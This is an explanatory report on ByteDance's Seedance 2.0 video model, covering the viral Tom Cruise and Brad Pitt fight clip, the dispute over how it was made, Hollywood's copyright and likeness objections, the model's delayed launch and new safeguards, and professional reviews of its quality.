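The clip that most alarmed Hollywood was another celebrity fight. It shows realistic likenesses of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, both dressed in black, on a rooftop in a desolate city. They start some distance apart, trade punches and duck, and Cruise finishes with a roundhouse kick, according to the entertainment site mxdwn. The camera moves with them and the angle changes several times. The clip lasts 15 seconds, the longest Seedance 2.0 can generate in one run.

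Ruairi Robinson, an Oscar-nominated Irish director who made the science-fiction film *The Last Days on Mars*, posted the fight video on X on 10 February 2026 (11 February in Europe). "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote. He added that if the people who kept saying Hollywood was "cooked" (finished) were right, perhaps they were cooked too.

He followed it with variants. In one, the fake Pitt accuses the fake Cruise of killing the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and Cruise replies that Epstein knew too much about "our Russia operations". In others, the two fight zombie ninjas and robots, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ (2026). The variants differed in dialogue, character details and camera angles, but ARY News' *Tom Cruise, Brad Pitt* (2026) reported that they kept the same setting and "core fight choreography".

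Robinson later told The Times that he had made the video "as a dumb joke" and that he reacted to the result with "Oh shit" (*Why an Irish film-maker’s AI Epstein video has Hollywood terrified*, 2026). The article attributes the Epstein version to the two-line prompt, although Robinson had said that the first clip came from that prompt.

The clip had 1.3 million views on X within 48 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Hollywood Panics After AI Makes Tom Cruise Fight Brad Pitt*. Slashdot's *ByteDance's Seedance 2 Criticized Over AI-Generated Video of Tom Cruise* reported 1.5 million on 14 February. Two days later, Inside Edition's *Uproar Over AI-Generated Brad Pitt And Tom Cruise Fight Scene* (2026) reported more than 5 million. The original post may have grown that quickly, since the story had reached television by then. But Inside Edition did not specify which posts it counted, so its total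 may include copies and variants. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, so these figures don't measure how many people watched the fight.

### "It's likely over for us"

Rhett Reese, who co-wrote the Deadpool films, reposted the clip with the comment "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us." The Week's *Pitt vs. Cruise* credits his repost with making the video go viral. Many people therefore first saw the clip with his comment attached.

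Reese explained himself in a further post, predicting that one person at a computer would very soon be able to make a movie "indistinguishable from what Hollywood now releases" and that outsiders would gain access to filmmaking. Both predictions follow from lower production costs. A studio film needs a large crew and a lot of money, so somebody has to approve it before it is made. If one person could make a comparable film alone, they wouldn't need that approval. This would help people who have never had a way into the industry, and it would give established writers like Reese far more competitors.

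Reese treated the clip as evidence of where the technology was heading, but many of the replies were about what it could already do. *The Tom Cruise & Brad Pitt AI Fight Video Was a Sham* (Redmond, 2026) reported that "half the internet" joked that of course the writer of Deadpool would feel threatened by 15 seconds of punching. The objection behind the joke was reasonable, because a film has to sustain a story and characters that people care about, and a fight this short requires neither.

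No Film School's *Viral AI Fight Between Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt Sparks Alarm* made a longer version of the objection. It conceded that the lighting and movement were "startlingly close" to an expensive studio action movie, but called the clip too short to be more than a proof of concept. It also said the scene was easy, with plain black clothes, a dull roof and an unidentifiable city. The writer suspected that recognizable landmarks and more natural costumes would expose the model's weaknesses, and that the last 10 percent of quality would be much harder to reach than the first 90. The writer also wanted to see a story sustained for at least five minutes, which would take at least 20 full-length generations with Seedance 2.0.

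Opinions of the fight itself varied just as much. Nick Schager of The Daily Beast, quoted in The Week, found the clip "virtually indistinguishable from reality". Simu Liu, the star of Marvel's martial-arts film *Shang-Chi*, wrote that anyone who had ever watched a martial arts movie would know it was terrible, according to *AI behind viral Tom Cruise clip denounced for “massive” copyright infringement* (Tilly, 2026). Schager may have been judging how real the images looked, while Liu was judging how well the fight was staged.

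The Will Smith spaghetti clips support Reese's claim about how quickly the visuals are improving, but they are much weaker evidence of how soon a model will sustain a story for 90 minutes. ByteDance has since doubled the maximum clip length with Seedance 2.5. Its *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* describes a short film shown at that launch as "produced end-to-end" with the model. The five-minute story that No Film School asked for would now take at least ten generated clips, and someone would still have to write it and choose among the results.

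Robinson's prediction was narrower than Reese's because it concerned visual effects, which can become much cheaper without making writers or directors unnecessary. He told The Times that many people had had "their heads in the sand", and asked why a Marvel film should spend seven months simulating a tidal wave when a prompt could produce something comparable in minutes. He had done this kind of work himself. In *How Ruairi Robinson used AI to dance with death*, an interview with the advertising trade magazine shots about an earlier project, he said he had spent two years on the visual effects for his live-action short *ICE*, and called it "torture".

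### The stuntmen on the green screen

On 18 February, a week after the clip spread, Aron Peterson used his website, Shokunin Studio, to challenge Robinson's account. Peterson is a writer and software developer who has also worked in film production and visual effects.

He wrote that the clip lacked the usual errors of AI video, unlike other Seedance demonstrations. The camera also moved as if handheld, which in his experience AI models imitate badly. He therefore suspected that Robinson had used video-to-video generation, with real footage for the movement and pictures of Cruise and Pitt for the faces.

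Peterson then went to what he described as Seedance's website. Within ten seconds, he wrote, he found footage of two stuntmen performing the same choreography in front of a green screen. The site used the footage in a different demonstration, in which a prompt turned it into an anime-style fight. He posted a YouTube video comparing the stuntmen with Cruise and Pitt.

He also noticed that some punches clearly missed, but the men sometimes reacted as if they had been hit. Actors do this to avoid hurting each other, but he thought a purely AI-generated fight would have no reason to include it. He concluded that a crew had filmed stuntmen from several angles, and that someone had generated a clip for each angle and joined the clips "for marketing". Still, he asked Robinson and ByteDance whether the input had been just two lines of text or also "green screen video footage, and face references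 too".

Others quickly treated the question as settled. The television writer David Slack called the clip "a con". The games site Kotaku (2026) was more careful, calling Robinson's claimed breakthrough "probably still snake oil". On the entertainment site Pajiba, Redmond called the video "a sham" in his headline and accused Seedance in the article of faking its results to build hype.

One publication, The A.V. Club, looked for the green-screen footage on Seedance's site. Its *Great job, Internet!* article reported that it could not find the footage and that links to further examples led to error pages. It thought the footage might be behind a paywall. The A.V. Club still found Peterson's side-by-side video convincing and told Marvel screenwriters to "rest easy". Kotaku and Redmond also relied on Peterson's account, so these articles are not independent findings.

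### Testing Peterson's inference

Robinson's caption and Peterson's discovery can both be accurate, because a user can attach reference files to a prompt. Two lines are enough to instruct the model to turn the fighters in an uploaded video into Cruise and Pitt and move them to a ruined rooftop. A reference video makes such a short prompt more plausible, because the text doesn't have to describe the fight. By comparison, the text-only sample prompt for a figure-skating routine in ByteDance's launch post runs to more than 100 words and describes the routine stage by stage.

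Journalists added the claim that text was the only input, which Robinson had not written. Deseret News (2026), for example, reported him as saying that the tool had generated the scene "entirely on its own". Most readers would probably still have understood his caption that way, and a director who knew that stuntmen had supplied the choreography could have expected them to. If he did use the footage, the caption was misleading even if it was literally true.

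The matching footage is good evidence that the two videos are connected, since two fights are very unlikely to share the same sequence of moves by chance. But it doesn't establish who used the stunt footage, how they used it or what they typed. It also doesn't prove that the men on the green screen were real, and Peterson appears to have identified them as stuntmen only by looking at them. ByteDance said the people used as character references in its launch demonstrations were either licensed or AI-generated, though this may not cover the footage Peterson found.

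The simplest explanation is that Robinson gave the model the green-screen video as a reference. His variants also suggest this, because two lines of text alone should produce a new fight on every run. If ARY News was right that the choreography stayed the same while the characters and camera angles changed, Robinson probably gave the model something besides the text. That could have been the stunt footage, or his own first clip reused as a reference for the others. ARY News published its description six days before Peterson's post, so Peterson's theory cannot have influenced it. However, its phrase "core fight choreography" is loose and might mean little more than that two men punch each other on a roof in each version.

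The Decoder reported at launch that ByteDance blocked uploads of real faces, which complicates this explanation. The block should have stopped a user from uploading photographs of Cruise and Pitt, and perhaps the stunt video as well. The photographs may have been unnecessary if the model could produce both faces from the actors' names. Many AI video sites also let users rerun a sample with its files already attached and change only the text. If Robinson did that with the stunt video, his description of the work to his critics, "typing two lines and pressing a button", would be literally true. Nobody has established that he did, and the filter may have failed or not applied to the service he used.

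The model may instead have learned the choreography in training, in which case Robinson could have typed two lines, attached nothing and still received the stuntmen's fight. Generative models sometimes reproduce parts of their training data, and outsiders can't check what data Seedance was trained on. Reproducing a whole fight this closely would be unusual, however, so a reference video remains the more likely explanation.

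No Film School gave a different account of the clip's origin, writing that it "originated from a Chinese company" and that Robinson then tweeted it. The article named no company or source, and may have confused the maker of the model with the maker of the clip. Robinson's remark about pressing a button implies that he made the clip himself. It is unclear how he got access to the model, since he posted the clip during the closed test in China, before the official launch. ByteDance might have given him access, or he might have used someone else's account. The word "marketing" would be fairer if ByteDance gave him access, but there is no evidence that the company paid him or asked him to post.

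Peterson's other clues are weaker evidence than the footage. His argument about camera movement relies on the weaknesses of earlier models, and he acknowledged that Seedance 2.0 was newer and more reliable. ByteDance advertised that the model could plan its own camera work from a text prompt or copy camera movement from an uploaded video, so a realistic handheld shot could have come from either method.

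The missed punches don't show which method was used either. No Film School had noticed them before Peterson, and found it funny that the actors seemed to be pulling their punches when no real people were involved. A video model learns fights from existing footage, much of which presumably shows actors deliberately missing each other, so it will imitate the misses too. Contact between bodies is also hard to generate, so some of the misses may be mistakes.

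Peterson was probably wrong that someone must have generated a separate clip for each angle. The model can cut between angles within a single run. The clip is also exactly 15 seconds long, the model's maximum, which suggests a single run because an editor joining clips could have stopped at any length.

Kotaku took Peterson's evidence to mean that the clip was probably just new faces and a new background laid over existing footage. That describes an ordinary face swap, which leaves most of the original picture in place. In video-to-video generation, the model follows the movement in the source but generates entirely new frames, including the bodies, clothes and light. If the clip was made this way, the stuntmen would still deserve credit for the choreography.

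Neither Robinson nor ByteDance appears to have answered Peterson publicly. Robinson had said he typed two lines by 13 February, five days before Peterson's post, in reply to people angry that he had used AI at all. The Times interview, published in March, also mentioned the two-line prompt but not reference footage or Peterson. This gives Robinson's original account some support, but the newspaper described the prompt in its own words, and there is no sign that the interviewer asked him about other inputs.

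No one seems to have published a controlled attempt to reproduce the clip. A useful test would be to run a two-line prompt many times without any reference, then repeat it with the green-screen video attached. If the stuntmen's choreography appeared only in the second set, the training-data explanation would become very unlikely. The dispute is about the movement, so the test wouldn't need Cruise's and Pitt's faces, which ByteDance's later restrictions might block. Robinson could settle the matter faster by publishing his prompt and a list of any files he attached.

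If Peterson's comparison is accurate, he was probably right that the clip was video-to-video, but he did not show that the two-line prompt was a lie.

### What each answer would mean for Hollywood

If Robinson used only text and the model did not copy the fight from its training data, then the model itself generated the moves, camera placement and cuts between angles. In a real production, stunt performers, a fight coordinator, a camera crew and an editor do that work. This is close to what frightened Reese, though the clip lasts only 15 seconds.

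It would still be unclear how many attempts the clip took, because "2 line prompt" describes only the length of the instruction. Robinson told *shots* that for his earlier AI music video, he ran several sessions at once, kept the good footage and adjusted the prompts when he didn't like the results. He then edited the footage, added effects and corrected the color. That project used different tools, and a single clip may have needed none of this work. Needing many attempts would make the model less reliable than the post made it seem, but even 100 attempts at a 15-second clip would have cost only about $450 at the prices that outside companies charged for Seedance in the spring.

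If he used the stunt footage, people did an important part of the work, and Reese's person at a computer would need to find or film a fight before generating one. That is only a little comfort to stunt performers, because a company could pay two of them for a day and reuse their movements in many productions for years. The green-screen fight had already been turned into an anime scene, and it could become a fight between any two characters on any set. The model would also have replaced the location, the costumes, the lighting and most of the visual effects.

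Actors have the same reason to worry in both cases. Cruise and Pitt took no part in the video, and using a stuntman's movements doesn't mean they consented. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, objected to unauthorized use of copyrighted works. That objection applies however Robinson made the clip. Video-to-video may worry a star more, because it lets someone choose exactly what the copy of his body does.

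Peterson's discovery that stuntmen supplied the punches doesn't justify the A.V. Club's reassurance to screenwriters. The original clip is a fight with almost no story, so it was already poor evidence that a model could replace a writer. Reese's forecast depends on whether models can sustain a whole film, which the clip could not test.

Redmond's charge that Seedance faked its results is also hard to reconcile with how ByteDance promoted the model. The company openly advertised copying movement from uploaded videos, which The Decoder called the standout new feature. If Robinson used this feature, the clip fairly demonstrates the product but has a misleading caption. ByteDance was just as open about hoping to replace the work of film crews. Its April technical report, *Seedance 2.0*, promotes the model as a way to cut costs by "replacing complex visual effects production and live-action shooting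 workflows".

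## How studios, actors and ByteDance responded

The Motion Picture Association (MPA) objected to Seedance 2.0 two days after Robinson posted the fight between Cruise and Pitt. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works without permission "on a massive scale" in a single day, and told the company to stop immediately, as Mann reported in *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (2026). TechRadar's *'This is unacceptable'* dates the statement to Thursday 12 February 2026, the day of the official launch. Ortutay dates it to Tuesday, before the launch, probably by mistake.

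Three more objections followed on Friday 13 February. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, condemned "the unauthorized use of our members' voices and likenesses". Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter. Kimi Onoda, Japan's minister in charge of intellectual property strategy, said the country could not overlook the use of copyrighted material without permission. One clip circulating in Japan showed the television superhero Ultraman fighting the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi.

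Accounts of Japan's next step differ in tone. Jiji Press' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026) described a plan to establish the facts and seek improvements together with the company. Kwaak's *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters* (2026) reported that the government had directed ByteDance to act. The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reported that the inquiry also concerned anime characters.

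Paramount Skydance sent its own letter over the weekend. On Sunday 15 February, ByteDance told its critics that it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards against unauthorized use "by users". Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters in the following days. The MPA sent one on 20 February, and Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026) described it as the association's first such letter to a major AI company. The MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to set out in writing what it had done.

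Two US senators, Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Peter Welch, went further in a letter that The Washington Times (2026) dated to Monday 16 March. They told ByteDance to shut the model down and remove unlicensed material from its data, and called the company's promises "a delay tactic" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). The letter had no legal force and was inaccurate in places. The senators listed the Cruise and Pitt fight among clips made within 24 hours of the launch, though Robinson had posted it before the launch. They also accused ByteDance of introducing the model into American markets, where it had not yet been released.

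### Training, characters and faces

Critics complained that ByteDance had trained the model on copyrighted films, that its output showed copyrighted characters, and that it showed real people who had never agreed to appear. These complaints depend on different evidence. Copyright law covers the first two, but it doesn't protect a person's face or voice. In the United States, those fall mainly under state right-of-publicity laws, which let people control commercial use of their identity.

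The MPA emphasized training because that argument makes ByteDance responsible rather than its users. In a letter that Davies reported on in *Hollywood studios escalate dispute over ByteDance's 'pervasive copyright infringement'*, the MPA rejected the company's phrase about unauthorized use by users. It argued that ByteDance itself had trained on the studios' works, "a necessary first step" toward infringing output. Warner Bros. called the use of its material "a deliberate design choice".

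ByteDance has not disclosed its training data, so outsiders have to infer it from the model's clips. If a model can draw SpongeBob from his name alone, it almost certainly learned from pictures of him. But those pictures could have come from trailers, fan art or toy advertisements, so a SpongeBob clip doesn't show that ByteDance copied whole episodes or films.

A close copy of a particular shot would be stronger evidence. The senators cited a creator who had compared a shot from the racing film *F1* with a near-exact Seedance version and claimed to have replicated the film's most expensive shot for nine cents. The model had probably seen the shot in training if the creator used only text, but the copy is not evidence about training if the creator uploaded the shot as a reference. The price is also doubtful, because even a four-second clip would have cost $1.20 at the prices outside companies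 charged in the spring, though the creator may have used much cheaper credits in a Chinese app.

The complaint about protected characters applies most clearly to the crossover fights, such as Thanos against Superman on Mars and Darth Vader against Deadpool with lightsabers. It also applies to the new endings that users made for *Game of Thrones* and *Stranger Things*, and to a short version of *The Lord of the Rings*. Disney wrote that ByteDance was treating its characters like "free public domain clip art", according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). The *Friends* otters are a less clear case because they depict the characters without the actors' faces.

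The complaint about likeness applies to the clips of LeBron James, Will Smith, and Ye with Kim Kardashian, as well as to the Cruise and Pitt fight. Although the fight clip triggered a copyright dispute, it shows no recognizable studio character, so the studios' copyright claim against it depends mostly on how ByteDance trained the model. SAG-AFTRA's complaint about consent applies to the clip directly.

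Both complaints apply to many clips. A new ending for *Stranger Things* uses Netflix's characters and the faces of the actors who play them, and the Ultraman clip shows a protected character with a real prime minister. That overlap made it easier for the actors' union to side with the studios, its usual opponents in pay talks. The studios had another motive, according to TheWrap's *ByteDance Is Hollywood’s Latest AI Boogeyman*. They were about to enter labor negotiations in which AI would be a dominant topic, and condemning Seedance let them present themselves as defenders of creative workers.

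### The delayed release and the new limits

ByteDance had planned to release Seedance 2.0 worldwide in mid-March, through BytePlus for businesses and a separate app for consumers outside China. On 14 March the technology news site The Information reported that ByteDance had paused the launch. Reuters could not verify the report (*ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes*, 2026), but Caixin (2026) reported the same decision three days later, apparently from its own sources.

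During the pause, ByteDance's lawyers worked on the disputes while its engineers built more safeguards. The Decoder, summarizing The Information, reported that paying users in China complained that the new filters rejected harmless prompts much more often. ByteDance also let business customers make content only for distribution in China, and reportedly wanted a commitment of at least 10 million yuan (about $1.45 million) before it would negotiate.

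After the pause, American subscribers got the model on 7 April, roughly three weeks later than originally planned. By then ByteDance had hired an outside company for red-teaming (deliberately trying to defeat a system's safeguards). CapCut would not make videos from images or footage containing real faces, and it tried to block protected characters. Each video also carried an invisible watermark that can help people identify it as AI-made.

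These limits targeted the kinds of clips that had spread fastest. Without face uploads, a user can't make a LeBron James video from his photograph. If the character filter works, it blocks "Thanos fights Superman" before the model generates any video. Users can still make an invented hero fight an invented monster, but viewers don't know either character, so the joke is lost and they can't immediately judge how accurate the video is.

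ByteDance suspended face uploads around the launch, yet celebrity clips kept appearing. Blocking uploads doesn't stop a user from typing a celebrity's name, so preventing these clips requires a filter on the prompt or the finished video. For Seedance 2.5, CapCut listed prompt blocking, content moderation and user reports among its defenses against unauthorized likenesses.

Blocking every real face also stops uses that harm nobody. A filmmaker may have a signed agreement with an actor, but software can't detect that from a photograph. The rules also may not have been the same everywhere. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted in the spring that it was unclear whether CapCut's safeguards extended to videos made through outside companies.

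### The Sora 2 outcry

Hollywood had been through a similar dispute months earlier. OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 and at first required media companies to opt out if they didn't want their material used. It dropped that policy within days. On 6 October, Japan's Cabinet Office asked the company to prevent infringement, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025). In both cases, a company released a permissive model, users filled social media with videos of famous characters, and the company added restrictions after complaints.

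Most studios pressed OpenAI privately but attacked ByteDance in public within days. TheWrap attributed the difference to business relationships. OpenAI already had contacts in Hollywood, and in December Disney said it would invest $1 billion in the company and let Sora use some of its characters. ByteDance had no such ties, and TikTok competed with films and television for people's attention.

Some observers suspected that the outcry suited ByteDance. Ray Seilie, a lawyer, told TheWrap that letting people use the model freely had showcased it effectively. Barmack (2026), in *When Pitt Fought Cruise*, compared the launch to a "reconnaissance strike" in which ByteDance tested its capabilities, watched how Hollywood defended itself and withdrew. He also described a repeating cycle of launch, outrage and retreat.

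The cycle is real, but it doesn't show that ByteDance planned the outrage. The company had scheduled a worldwide release for the following month, and a fight with every major studio put it at risk. ByteDance may instead have expected, after watching OpenAI, that it could add restrictions later without much trouble.

### Infringement and quality

The MPA called infringement "a feature, not a bug" of Seedance. If infringement was also the main attraction, interest should have fallen once ByteDance restricted the model. Sora offers some support for this idea, since activity on the app declined after OpenAI limited the use of protected characters. Its daily users fell from about a million at launch to under 500,000 by the time OpenAI announced Sora's closure. But new apps often lose users when the novelty fades, so the restrictions may not have caused much of the decline.

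Blind votes are better evidence about quality. On leaderboards such as Arena, people compare two clips made from the same prompt without knowing which model made which, so a famous face gives neither model an advantage unless one of them refuses the prompt. In the spring, Seedance 2.0 led Arena's text-to-video ranking with an Elo score of 1,460, computed from many such votes. Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 was second with 1,444. Under the standard Elo formula, voters would prefer Seedance about 52 times in 100. These preliminary scores put Seedance among the best models available, but they don't show a lead large enough to explain its fame.

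Sales also held up after the restrictions. Customers outside China now provide half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). Overseas revenue grew nearly fivefold in six months, according to a person close to ByteDance's cloud business cited in *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The growth began from a low base, since the model had reached the United States only in April, but it shows that many people will pay for Seedance with the safeguards in place.

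Those customers have different needs from the people who shared clips in February. A carmaker making an advertisement, for example, has little need for film characters such as Thanos. In China, Tencent is among Seedance's three largest customers, and more than a quarter of the customers are outside the internet sector, in industries such as manufacturing, retail and health care.

The order of events in February also suggests that Seedance 2.0's quality would have drawn attention without the Hollywood dispute, since Chinese media shares jumped the day before Robinson posted his clip. But that attention came from investors and people who follow AI. Nearly all the clips that made Seedance general news used famous people or characters, and no union issued a statement about ByteDance's own demonstration, which showed two anonymous swordsmen.

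Hollywood was alarmed in 2026 because the copies were now good as well as unauthorized. ModelScope had also generated Will Smith without permission in 2023, but people laughed because the result was so bad. Seedance 2.0 would probably have impressed professionals even if its videos had shown only invented characters, but more slowly, and far fewer people would have heard of it.

### The August agreement and the remaining lawsuit

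The studios do not appear to have sued ByteDance over Seedance. Atlas Cloud found no lawsuits five months after the launch, though it sells access to AI models and has an interest in reassuring customers. On 17 August the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on safeguards for Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. Rivkin said the two sides had spent several months in "constructive engagement".

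The memorandum is hard to assess because the parties released no specific details, according to TheWrap's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*. The announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), names TikTok, its American joint venture, CapCut and Dreamina "among others". It does not name ByteDance's Chinese apps, Jimeng and Doubao, or mention payment for past training or a license for future training. SAG-AFTRA is not a party, so actors still depend on ByteDance's rules and the law.

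Disney had announced a separate agreement with TikTok on 5 August. Participating creators will get material from hundreds of Disney films and series, and some of their short videos will appear on Disney+, starting with a trial in the United States. 凤凰网 credited this deal and the MPA memorandum with driving Seedance's overseas growth. The link to Disney is doubtful because Disney's (2026) announcement does not mention Seedance or AI generation. Most of the six months of growth had also passed before either agreement. No public license appears to let Seedance users generate Disney's characters.

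In February TheWrap told readers not to expect the "happy ending" that followed the Sora dispute. By August, however, ByteDance had an agreement with the studios' trade group. Disney's deal with OpenAI, meanwhile, had collapsed, as Lang noted in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+* (2026).

YouTube creators, rather than studios, have taken the complaint about training to court. They allege that ByteDance scraped millions of YouTube videos to train its text-to-video products. In early October a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to dismiss the case. She found it plausible that the creators had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage a judge decides only whether the allegations could support a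 claim, not whether they are true. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) gives an older model, MagicVideo, as an example of the products at issue, so the case may reveal little about Seedance.

As of early December 2026, ByteDance's stated policy is to block unauthorized likenesses and protected characters, and to put visible labels and invisible watermarks on the videos it allows. It reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026). That would be the first new generation of the model since the agreement with the MPA.

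## What video professionals found when they tested it

Much of Hollywood's alarm in February came from people who, like Rhett Reese, were reacting to a clip. Fewer professionals had tested the model themselves. Their assessments are more informative, though many of these testers had a commercial interest in AI video.

### Tim's test

Pan Tianhong, known online as Tim, founded MediaStorm, a popular Chinese channel about film and video. On 9 February, two days after limited testing began, he posted a video about Seedance 2.0 on the streaming site Bilibili. He called the results "terrifying" and said traditional film and television production had entered "a countdown to being swept away by an AI tsunami", according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. The video quickly drew millions of views.

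Pan mainly praised the camera work. CGTN reported that in fight scenes, the framing varied clearly from shot to shot and the camera angle changed often, much as they would under a human director. His praise was about directing more than picture quality, and he was well placed to judge it because he makes videos for a living. Reports of the test mention no payment from ByteDance, although a dramatic verdict helps a channel attract viewers.

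Pan then uploaded a photograph of his face, with no prompt or recording of his voice, and the model generated speech that sounded almost exactly like him. "The AI still knew what voice belonged to that face," he said. He also gave it a picture of the front of his company's building, and the resulting video showed the rear. Accounts of this second result differ. ECNS's *ByteDance's new AI video model draws copyright scrutiny after viral debut* (2026) mentions footage resembling the office building, while Sixth Tone describes the office environment and a rear view of Pan's own body.

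Pan took the results as near-confirmation that ByteDance had "extensively trained" the model on his company's videos. The voice is the best evidence for this. A photograph gives clues to a person's sex and age, which could be enough for a model to invent a plausible voice, but it doesn't reveal their accent, rhythm or exact pitch. If Seedance's training clips repeatedly paired Pan's face with his voice, the model could have learned to associate the two.

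The building is weaker evidence, because many buildings look similar from the front and back, so a model can infer one side from the other. If the video showed a particular door or staircase in the right place, the model was probably trained on footage of it. A rear view of Pan's body would be very weak evidence, since anyone could roughly guess it from a photograph of his front.

Pan judged the voice's likeness himself, and the reports don't say how many times he ran the test. A stricter test would use photographs of people who have never appeared in public videos, and their friends would try to pick the right voice from several. If the model matched voices only for people with many videos online, the obvious explanation would be that its training data included those videos.

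Even then, nobody outside ByteDance could tell how many of MediaStorm's videos it had used, or whether it had permission. The footage might have come from one of ByteDance's own platforms, under terms that users had accepted. No Film School complained in *Seedance 2.0 Brings Phenomenal AI Video and a Ton of Red Flags* that the company had a poor record of explaining where it gets its training data and whether that includes videos uploaded to TikTok.

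### The suspension of the voice feature

ByteDance responded the same day. A staff member told creators in a company-run WeChat group that the model had attracted far more attention than expected and no longer supported real-person material as a primary reference, according to ECNS. Jimeng and Doubao also added a live check that required users to record their own image and voice before creating a digital avatar, according to TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026).

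The ability was probably a side effect of training on faces and voices together rather than a deliberately designed feature. Blocking a photograph of Pan does not remove what the model learned about him. It is unknown whether the model could still produce his voice from his name, or give it to an invented character who happened to look like him.

At least one outside company, Adobe, also blocks real faces in the version of Seedance it offers through Firefly. Its help page *Generate videos with Seedance* states that reference images and videos can't contain real faces, though customers can still describe a face in words.

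### The praise from Feng Ji and Charles Curran

Feng Ji, who produced the video game *Black Myth: Wukong*, called Seedance 2.0 "the strongest video generation model on Earth at present, bar none". ECNS traces the remark to a Weibo post from 9 February, and Sixth Tone reports a shorter version, so the attribution looks sound. Feng was comparing Seedance with other AI models, so the remark doesn't show that it is good enough for film. In the same post, Feng warned that realistic fake videos would become "extremely easy to produce" and urged people to teach their families to check where videos come from.

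It is less clear whether Feng had used the model. CGTN wrote that he "said that after using the model, the video content industry could see" a surge in production, which could mean that he had tried it or that he was predicting what would happen once the industry used it. He has no obvious commercial interest in ByteDance.

The praise from Charles Curran, described as an American director, is harder to confirm. Deep News reported that he tried the model and said it "might actually disrupt Hollywood". He reportedly used it to make a trailer of 1 minute 24 seconds for his unreleased live-action film in 20 minutes and for $60. No other report seems to support the quotation, and the Deep News article, which promotes Beijing's Haidian district, also misquoted Elon Musk.

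The figures are possible. At the $0.30 per second that outside companies charged in the spring, $60 would buy 200 seconds of video, or about 13 full-length clips. CGTN reported that each generation took about a minute, so Curran could have made 13 clips one after another and had seven minutes left to choose and edit the best shots. That is very little time, so he probably either planned the trailer beforehand or counted only the generation in the 20 minutes. A trailer is also an easier test than a scene, because it can jump between unrelated moments.

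### Other favorable verdicts

A post on Glen Rhodes's technology blog, also titled *Seedance 2.0*, made the strongest claim about realism, calling short films made with the model "genuinely difficult to distinguish from real production footage". The post describes no test and names no films. No Film School, also judging from clips on social media, found the results "quite phenomenal" but still saw many of the sloppy traits of AI video.

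Tang, a professional AI video creator who had used the model, told Sixth Tone that a one-minute video now took her about half a day instead of three or four days. She praised the acting, camera movement and effects. She was one of Jimeng's top collaborators, so she had a commercial tie to the product. But she also ran an account that taught people to make AI videos, and an easier tool made her technical knowledge less valuable.

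In May, Duncan McWilliam, the founder of the effects company Outpost VFX, spoke at an event that ByteDance's cloud business held during the Cannes film festival. The director Jia Zhangke also praised the model there. McWilliam said that in conventional filmmaking, each department works from its own understanding of the script, and information gets lost as work passes between them. With Seedance, he said, all the departments could see a version of the scene before the shoot and agree on what they were making. Yang (2026), in *在人物一致性、画面稳定性和镜头连贯性上技术优势明显*, a report for China's Science and Technology Daily, did not say whether Outpost had used the model on a film.

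### The Curious Refuge review

The most useful early review was *Is Seedance 2.0 Overhyped?* by Curious Refuge, a company that sells training in AI filmmaking. The review tested the model on movement, effects, continuity, fine detail, speech and resolution, and compared several Seedance clips with ones from Kling 3.0. The reviewers used a third-party service because the model had not yet been released worldwide.

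The reviewers liked Seedance's movement most. Characters seemed to have weight, and running, driving and falling looked believable. Seedance clearly beat Kling on an effects shot that would normally be "insanely expensive", and it kept a character and setting more consistent across several shots built from one reference image. Its lip-syncing was also better than Kling's, but the reviewers found the delivery "super robotic" and subtle emotion weak.

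Poor detail was probably Seedance 2.0's biggest weakness. The clips looked "amazing" on a phone, but zooming in revealed soft edges, warped faces and compression damage. People in a crowd had so little detail that the reviewers doubted upscaling software could improve them much. The reviewers also criticized the limited color depth and the 720p resolution, which some rivals had already passed.

They concluded that Seedance was the best model yet but lacked the "resolution, legal reliability, and professional stability" that a major studio production requires. They recommended it for storyboards, previsualization (rough versions of scenes used to plan a shoot), social media, independent animation and some effects work.

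Curious Refuge benefits when people take AI video seriously, so its criticism of the picture is more credible than its enthusiasm. Its conclusion that the tool needs a skilled human also favors the company, which sells training in those skills, and the review ends by offering a free introductory course. The review doesn't report how many attempts each clip took.

### What production footage has to survive

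Unlike a clip on social media, which has to look good only once and on a small screen, a shot in a film has to look good when it is enlarged, recolored and placed between other shots, often after someone has asked for changes.

On a phone held upright, a widescreen clip is about 7 centimeters wide. Each of the 1,280 pixel columns in a 720p frame is about 0.05 millimeters across, too fine for most people to make out at a normal viewing distance. On a cinema screen 12 meters wide, each column is more than 9 millimeters across. Someone sitting 12 meters away can distinguish details of about 3.5 millimeters, so the picture will look soft. A smeared face in a crowd, too small to notice on the phone, may be as large as a real person's on the cinema screen. Upscaling software would have to add facial details that the model never properly generated.

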